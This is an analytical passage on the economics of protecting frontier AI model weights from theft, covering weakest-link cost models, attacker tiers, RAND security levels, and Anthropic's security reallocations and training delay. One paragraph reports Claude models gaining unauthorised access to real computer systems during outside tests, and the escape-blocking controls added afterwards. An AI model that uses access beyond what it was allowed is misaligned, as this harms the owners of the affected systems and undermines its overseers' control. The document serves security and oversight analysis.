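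The developer with four routes has spent 21.5 to make each of them cost the thief 10. If a new AI model cuts the cost of the software route by 60 percent, the cost of theft falls to 4. Then 13 of the 21.5 no longer has any effect, because it went into raising the cost of the credentials and insider routes above 4. If new spending on software defences also becomes 60 percent less effective, the developer needs to spend another 15, or 70 percent of what it has already spent, to get back to 10.

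Taking the money from the insider route would be a mistake, though. Those defences go unused only while the software route is easy to attack, and the developer will need them again as soon as it repairs that route.

Each new model also makes old tests less reliable. A red team that needed 45 days with last year's tools may need far fewer with this year's, so the developer becomes less certain again even if it has changed nothing. This strengthens the case for repeating tests whenever a much better model appears, and for hard barriers, whose effect on the thief depends less on the price of labour.

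### Anthropic's reallocation in spring 2026

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company's security team concluded in early April that exposure was growing faster than defences. The team gave three reasons. Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Employees were using autonomous AI agents on a scale that the existing access controls and monitoring were not built for. And the company was adding infrastructure too quickly for a security effort of fixed size to keep up.

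Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved temporarily from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had returned by early summer. If the 150 engineers stayed for three months, they did nearly 40 person-years of work, not counting the effect of product delays. Anthropic has not published the cost or the criteria, so outsiders can't tell whether the teams stopped when theft had become harder or when they had finished a list of tasks.

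Several of the changes affect many attack routes at once. Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic unless someone has allowed it, and made internal services verify each other's identity. It also retired old systems, which removes routes instead of hardening them.

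Anthropic spent this money in advance, since it reported no theft of weights that prompted the spending. But the effort did not cover the tests that outside organisations run on its models. In July, the company disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during such tests, because someone had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic found that it had been relying largely on one layer, the configuration of the test environment. It then added others, including software that blocks escape attempts as they happen.

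That second round of spending closely follows the iterated weakest link model. An incident exposed a weak point nobody had ranked highly, and the defender then fixed it. Anthropic could learn this way because the incident was visible and it lost no model weights. The owners of the systems that its models entered had not agreed to bear the consequences, and Böhme and Moore's model leaves out such costs to third parties.

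### The same tools in defenders' hands

Defenders can also use AI to find flaws, and once they fix a flaw, attackers can no longer use it. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, as they did from earlier automated testing tools, but think attackers could have the advantage during the transition.

How quickly the defender can repair what it finds may decide the matter. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) describes a race in which the defender invests first and the attacker then decides how hard to search for a flaw. With *m* for the rate at which the defender finds flaws and *μ* for the rate at which it repairs them, the attacker gives up searching once

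*mμ* > *vr*/*c*,

where *v* is what a successful attack is worth, *r* is how productive the attacker's search is, and *c* is what the search costs. Below that threshold, the attacker succeeds with probability 1 − √(*mμc*/*vr*).

Suppose a defender is exactly at the threshold for deterrence, and AI then doubles the productivity of the attacker's search and halves its cost. The threshold becomes four times as high, and the attacker's chance of success rises from zero to 50 percent. The defender can restore deterrence by finding and repairing flaws twice as fast. If it can't repair them any faster, it has to find them four times as fast.

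Repair seems to be the harder part to speed up. Lbath and colleagues studied a large disclosure programme that gives software makers 120 days to fix a flaw. The median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Makers handled more flaws over that period but did not fix them any faster. One reason, according to *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), is that attackers can adapt to a defence as soon as they meet it, while defenders have to change working systems without breaking them.

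The results depend heavily on who owns the code. Three companies that used AI to search their own software shipped many times more fixes than before. When finders sent large batches of reports to outside maintainers, only 5 to 26 percent of the reports led to a fix, although some of those programmes are older than AI tools and the reports differ in quality. An AI developer can therefore expect to gain most from searching the software it writes itself. It often has to wait for someone else to fix flaws in its operating systems, network equipment and cloud services, and may need to isolate the affected system in the meantime.

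Frontier developers have one advantage over most defenders: they can use their best models before anyone outside can. The lead is short, since the open-weight GLM 5.3 came out four months after Mythos Preview became available to selected partners. In Anthropic's comparison, GLM 5.3 built complete browser attacks in 12 percent of attempts, against 14 percent for Mythos Preview. Lbath and colleagues advise organisations with early access to search their most exposed code first. For a developer, that includes any code between the internet and the model weights, and the developer has a few months to fix what it finds before a much wider group of attackers can run the same search.

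## Attacker tiers, thresholds and the budgets of AI developers

Fixing flaws before attackers find them makes the weights more expensive to steal, but this protects the weights only if the higher cost exceeds some attacker's limit. An attacker's limit is the most it can spend or the most the weights are worth to it, whichever is lower. A gang with a limit of 8 will steal the weights whether its cheapest route costs 2 or 7, and will give up only if that route costs more than 8.

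### A smooth rise in cost, and protection in steps

Suppose the developer in the four-route example has not bought the shared control, and three thieves want to steal from it: an amateur who can spend 2, a gang that can spend 8 and a state agency that can spend 100.

| Spent on defence | Cost of theft | Who can still afford it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | Amateur, gang, state |
| 1 | 3 | Gang, state |
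| 4 | 5 | Gang, state |
| 14.5 | 8 | Gang, state |
| 15 | 8.1 | State |
| 21.5 | 10 | State |

Spending 1 keeps out the amateur. The next 13.5 raises the cost of theft from 3 to 8 but keeps out no one else, and spending slightly more then stops the gang. To stop the state as well, the developer would have to spend almost 700 in total, assuming that spending hardens the supplier route at the rate in the example. If nothing hardens that route, the cost of theft stays at 10 and no budget is large enough to stop the state.

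A real developer doesn't know any attacker's limit exactly, so the steps become slopes. If the gang's limit is equally likely to be anything from 6 to 10, raising spending from 1 to 7.5 still stops no additional attackers. After that, each additional unit of spending adds about seven percentage points to the chance that the gang gives up, until it is certain to do so at 21.5. The flat stretches remain wherever no attacker's limit is likely to fall. They may be long in practice, since RAND assigns a top-priority state operation a hundred times the budget of a standard one, although many real attackers probably have budgets in between.

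The limit on an attacker's spending can also rise. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that America's National Security Agency warned on 2 December 2026 that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to encryption. A state that wants those discoveries has more to gain from breaking into the companies, and might turn a standard operation into a top-priority one. The developer would then face an attacker with up to $1 billion to spend instead of $10 million, even though its own defences had not weakened.

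### Why an incomplete package may buy little

To stop the gang, the developer in the example must spend 3.5 on credentials, 5 on exploits and 6 on the insider route. Suppose it pays for the first two but puts off the insider programme because the staff dislike it. The gang then bribes an engineer, at a cost of 5. The developer has spent 8.5 and has no protection from the gang, when spending 4 would have made theft just as expensive. If it can't afford the full 14.5, on these assumptions it does better to stop the amateur and save the rest of its money until it can.

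Each of RAND's security levels is likewise a package of measures meant to stop a whole tier of attackers. A developer with nine-tenths of the SL3 measures may therefore have little more than SL2 protection against a gang that is good at the attacks the missing tenth would have prevented.

Other gangs may not be able to use the gap. A gang that only breaks into computer networks gains nothing from a missing insider programme. Since gangs differ in their skills, an incomplete package will stop some of them. It is worth much less against one attacker with many skills, such as an intelligence service.

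### At level 3 or just below it

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on RAND's scale. According to Faisal, the newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not independently verify the report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

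Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. An outside assessor can miss both secret controls and open routes of attack that only insiders know about, so the lack of access makes the rating less reliable but doesn't suggest that the true level is higher.

"Just below" also covers a wide range of shortfalls. A company might lack one minor measure whose absence hardly any gang could exploit, or it might have no serious defence against a bribed engineer. The press accounts do not identify the missing measures, and without knowing them nobody can work out how the shortfall affects the cost of theft.

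There is much less disagreement about state attackers. Faisal reports that Anthropic, in its August 2026 risk report, called its security inadequate for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. Anthropic added that no frontier developer meets the necessary standard and that it was investing heavily to reach it. The remaining dispute is therefore mainly about how well the two companies can keep out criminals and dishonest employees.

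### Whom Anthropic's standard leaves out

The company standard that Anthropic calls ASL-3 is meant to protect weights against most attackers, including criminal groups, political hackers and corporate spies. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists the attackers that the standard does not cover:

- state programmes that target the company specifically, for example by compromising an insider or by using a new attack chain (a series of flaws that the attacker exploits one after another);
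- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing that can build new attack chains from zero-days;
- sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as one who has lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access to them. The definition depends on access, not skill, so an engineer who has never hacked anything qualifies if the job allows such a request. The only insiders the standard covers are those with neither kind of access.

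This helps explain how a company could meet its own standard and still fall short of RAND's SL3. SL3 is meant to stop attackers in RAND's OC3 tier, which includes an employee with access. Anthropic says that defending against the excluded attackers would take more investment than it has made so far.

Habryka's dispute with Anthropic employees on the forum LessWrong centred on the exclusion of insiders. The standard covers spies from rival companies. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose data centres run Claude, also develop their own AI models. If their staff with access to the weights count as insiders, as one Anthropic employee argued, the standard excludes most of them.

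The exclusion is coherent as a definition, because someone who can already reach the weights poses a different problem from someone who has to break in, and a company may reasonably decide to solve the two problems one at a time. But while the other two exclusions describe attackers, this one in effect describes a route, and attackers covered by the standard can use it. For example, the standard covers a crime syndicate but may not cover an engineer whom the syndicate bribes. If the bribe puts the attack outside the standard, Anthropic promises protection from the syndicate only when the syndicate uses some other route.

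The exclusion limits what Anthropic claims, but its controls can still work against the attackers it excludes. The rule that a second employee must approve access to the weights works mainly against insiders, including the excluded ones, and central monitoring may catch them too. But Anthropic sorts attacks on its weights into six categories, such as physical attacks and compromised suppliers, and has no category for the recruitment or coercion of staff.

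### Money and research time

According to Faisal, Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, sees a mismatch between what the AI companies say about risk and what they spend on security. The accounts of her criticism include no spending figure for either company, so readers can't use them to check her claim or to compare the spending with the thresholds in RAND's scale.

Money may not be AI developers' scarcest resource. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed on the stock market in November 2026 (Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The budget RAND assigns to a top-priority state attack is a little over 1 percent of that. A defender may have to spend far more than the attacker because it has to harden every route, but a company of this size could afford most of the defenses that are for sale.

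Research speed is harder to replace. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports Rosen's view that better security would require the companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and restrict what employees can see. These measures could slow the development of new models. If, hypothetically, new restrictions took up 5 percent of the working time of each of 2,000 technical employees, the company would lose as much work as if it had moved 100 of them to other jobs, and the loss would continue for as long as the restrictions did.

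The developer bears this cost itself, while much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people. In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a former member of Anthropic's security team names an "incentive problem" as one reason the task is so hard, and may partly mean this. Neuberger wants the companies "required to do a lot more". Rosen wants the government to help as well, by giving them classified threat assessments and specialist expertise.

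### How far to go, and how soon

Some people want developers to defend every route against states immediately. War on the Rocks (2025), an American publication on defence and foreign policy, called it very likely that Chinese intelligence services were already running sophisticated operations against American AI companies. On this view, every day without serious protection gives a state another chance to steal something that can't be recovered. The step argument partly supports this view, because a half-finished defence does not stop an attacker who can still afford the theft.

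In 2024, RAND judged its highest security level unachievable, and a developer still can't buy some of what it would need to reach that level, such as chips that resist physical attack. Until those gaps close, the cheapest route left to attackers limits how much protection the developer's other spending can provide.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4 for models that can dramatically speed up AI research, or that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons. For the research threshold, the aim is to keep even teams backed by top-tier states from becoming much more dangerous by stealing the weights. But RAND designed SL4 to stop only these states' standard operations, so a top-priority operation might still succeed.

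Anthropic won't commit to this level unilaterally. It argues that if one company paused to improve its security while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protection would set the pace. It makes some commitments that apply if it is confident that its competitors are doing the same, and it plans "moonshot" research into protection against the best-resourced attackers.

This argument is stronger for some attackers than for others. A state that would be content with any frontier model will take the easiest one to steal, so one company's sacrifice may only lead the state to steal from another company. But if a state wants Anthropic's model in particular, only better security at Anthropic and wherever else the model's weights are would stop it.

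A cheaper policy is to harden every route to level 3 and stop there. In the four-route example, this costs 15 and keeps out the amateur and the gang. If the developer can't reach the next step at any price, further spending appears wasted. Stopping at level 3 also spares researchers the restrictions required at the upper levels.

But a developer that stops just past a threshold has no margin. If new AI tools make every route 20 percent cheaper for the thief, the cost of theft falls from 8.1 to about 6.5 and the gang becomes a threat again. To keep the gang out despite that fall, the developer would have needed to spend a little over 21.5 beforehand, more than 40 percent above its original budget. Spending on the flat stretch beyond a threshold therefore has some value as insurance, and attack costs were changing quickly in 2026.

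Another policy is to start now on whatever takes longest. War on the Rocks notes that secure data centres and protected supply chains take years to build, while AI models improve in months. In TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, the report's co-author Edouard Harris warns that companies could end up with dozens of sites they cannot retrofit to the necessary standard. He and his co-authors think that even the most advanced sites then under construction were probably vulnerable.

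A package protects against its intended attacker only when it is complete, so protection can't begin until the slowest item is finished. Suppose a defence against states needs new login rules, which take a month, a staff vetting system, which takes a year, and an isolated data centre, which takes four years. If the developer starts building the data centre today and does the rest in the meantime, the defence is ready in four years. If it finishes the login rules and then the vetting system before starting the data centre, the defence takes a little over five. The login rules could wait until the last month if states were the only concern, but they also protect against criminals, which is a good reason to introduce them sooner.

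Managers who judge each purchase by what it adds this year will never approve the building, since it adds nothing until it is finished. Approving it is also risky, because four years is a long time in this industry and the developer would be fixing the size and layout of a site before knowing which chips or how many it will need there. Designing security into sites the developer already plans to build seems the least risky way to begin.

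### Anthropic's training delay

A developer can also gain time to improve its security by slowing down development. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training of its next model from November to January or later. The company is using the extra time, at least six weeks, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its makers intend. This is presumably the delay that the company had disclosed to investors. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that no incident prompted it. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

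Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that build and run its models to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already moved dozens in recent months, on top of the temporary reallocation in the spring. In six weeks, 100 people do about 12 person-years of work, and only part of this goes to security. That could be enough to remove unneeded copies of the weights, tighten limits on outbound data or cut the number of people with access, but six weeks is too short to build an isolated data centre.

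In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether. He thinks a halt is infeasible, would give up great benefits and could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. But he wants the industry to slow down enough to get through what he considers the most dangerous period. He calls six weeks very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes this passage in full.

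Others doubt that the delay is such a large sacrifice. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate it postpones dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and Rojas reports that it will make up some of the lost time but far from all of it. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had finished pre-training one set of models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway.

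Lifland's estimate is about how soon dangerous AI arrives. A delay can do little to change that and still help against theft, because it gives Anthropic six more weeks to improve its defences before the new model's weights exist. But the delay doesn't protect the models Anthropic already has, whose weights a capable thief can go after now. It also doesn't stop the company's research secrets from accumulating, because the smaller experiments that produce many of them are still running.

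Lifland would go much further. He thinks that making the risks from AI very small would take many years of slowdown, and that this probably requires an agreement with China because America's lead is much shorter than that. His main concern is AI that nobody can control, rather than theft, but an agreement could also affect security budgets. Anthropic says that organisations bound by a credible safety regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. If a developer could be sure that a state was complying with such a regime, it would have one fewer state to defend against and could meet the same standard of safety with less protection.

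Ortutay reports that Amodei also wants a law that would block the training or use of models above certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match. Such a law would slow every American developer by a similar amount. This would address much of Anthropic's objection to acting alone, though foreign developers could still carry on.

### Partial hardening against a state

Making a theft harder can reduce the damage or the odds of success long before a state can no longer afford to attempt it. A state that can pay 100 also still prefers to pay 10. The step argument omits these effects because it considers only the most the state can pay. It therefore implies that a developer should spend nothing on stopping a state that can afford the theft whatever the developer does.

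Delaying a theft makes it less valuable because models go out of date. Amodei says that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If a stolen model would save a Chinese developer nine months, and better defences add three months to the theft, the theft is worth roughly a third less. Delay works best against the first theft, because an intruder who stays in the network afterwards may be able to copy the next model without it.

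A longer operation also gives the defender more chances to notice it. With a 1 percent chance of detection each day, a thief who needs an extra 90 days has only about a 40 percent chance of going undetected for that time. If the thief is careful enough to reduce the daily chance of detection to 0.1 percent, the chance of going undetected rises to 91 percent. Slowing a thief down therefore helps a developer far more if it monitors its systems well. Anthropic says its limits on outbound data make removing the weights more time-consuming and detectable, but does not claim they make it impossible.

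Higher costs can also reduce the number of thieves. States differ in capability, and even the most capable give few operations top priority. Suppose ten agencies have spending limits of 10, 20 and so on up to 100, and each one that can afford the theft has an independent 10 percent chance a year of carrying it out. If the theft costs less than 10, the chance that at least one agency succeeds in a year is 65 percent. Raising the cost to 45 deters four of the ten and lowers that chance to 47 percent. The risk falls proportionally less than the number of thieves because any one of the remaining six can still carry out the theft.

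A well-defended route may also force a state to use three zero-days where one would have been enough, and the state could lose all three against every target if the developer notices. An agency with a large stock may accept this, but it wanted to use those zero-days on other targets too. Those targets get some of the benefit of the developer's defences, so the developer has less reason to pay for them than a government would. AI is also weakening this part of the case, since flaws that are cheaper to find are easier to replace.

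All four benefits depend on the state encountering the control. Stronger logins do not delay an agency that has recruited a technician at a cloud company. As in Ebel and Mitra's model, a state that still expects to gain from attacking may also respond to better defences by attacking more often.

Partial hardening is worth buying if it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs. Suppose a theft by a state would cost 500, and a control that costs 20, including lost research time, lowers the chance of theft from 30 percent to 24 percent. The expected loss falls by 30, so the control is worth buying even though the state still tries to steal the weights and would probably have failed without it. If the state can use a route that avoids the control, the chance stays at 30 percent and the developer has lost the 20. Monitoring, limits on outbound data and fewer copies of the weights are therefore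 better places to start than another layer on a single route, because a state has to deal with them on most of the routes it could choose.
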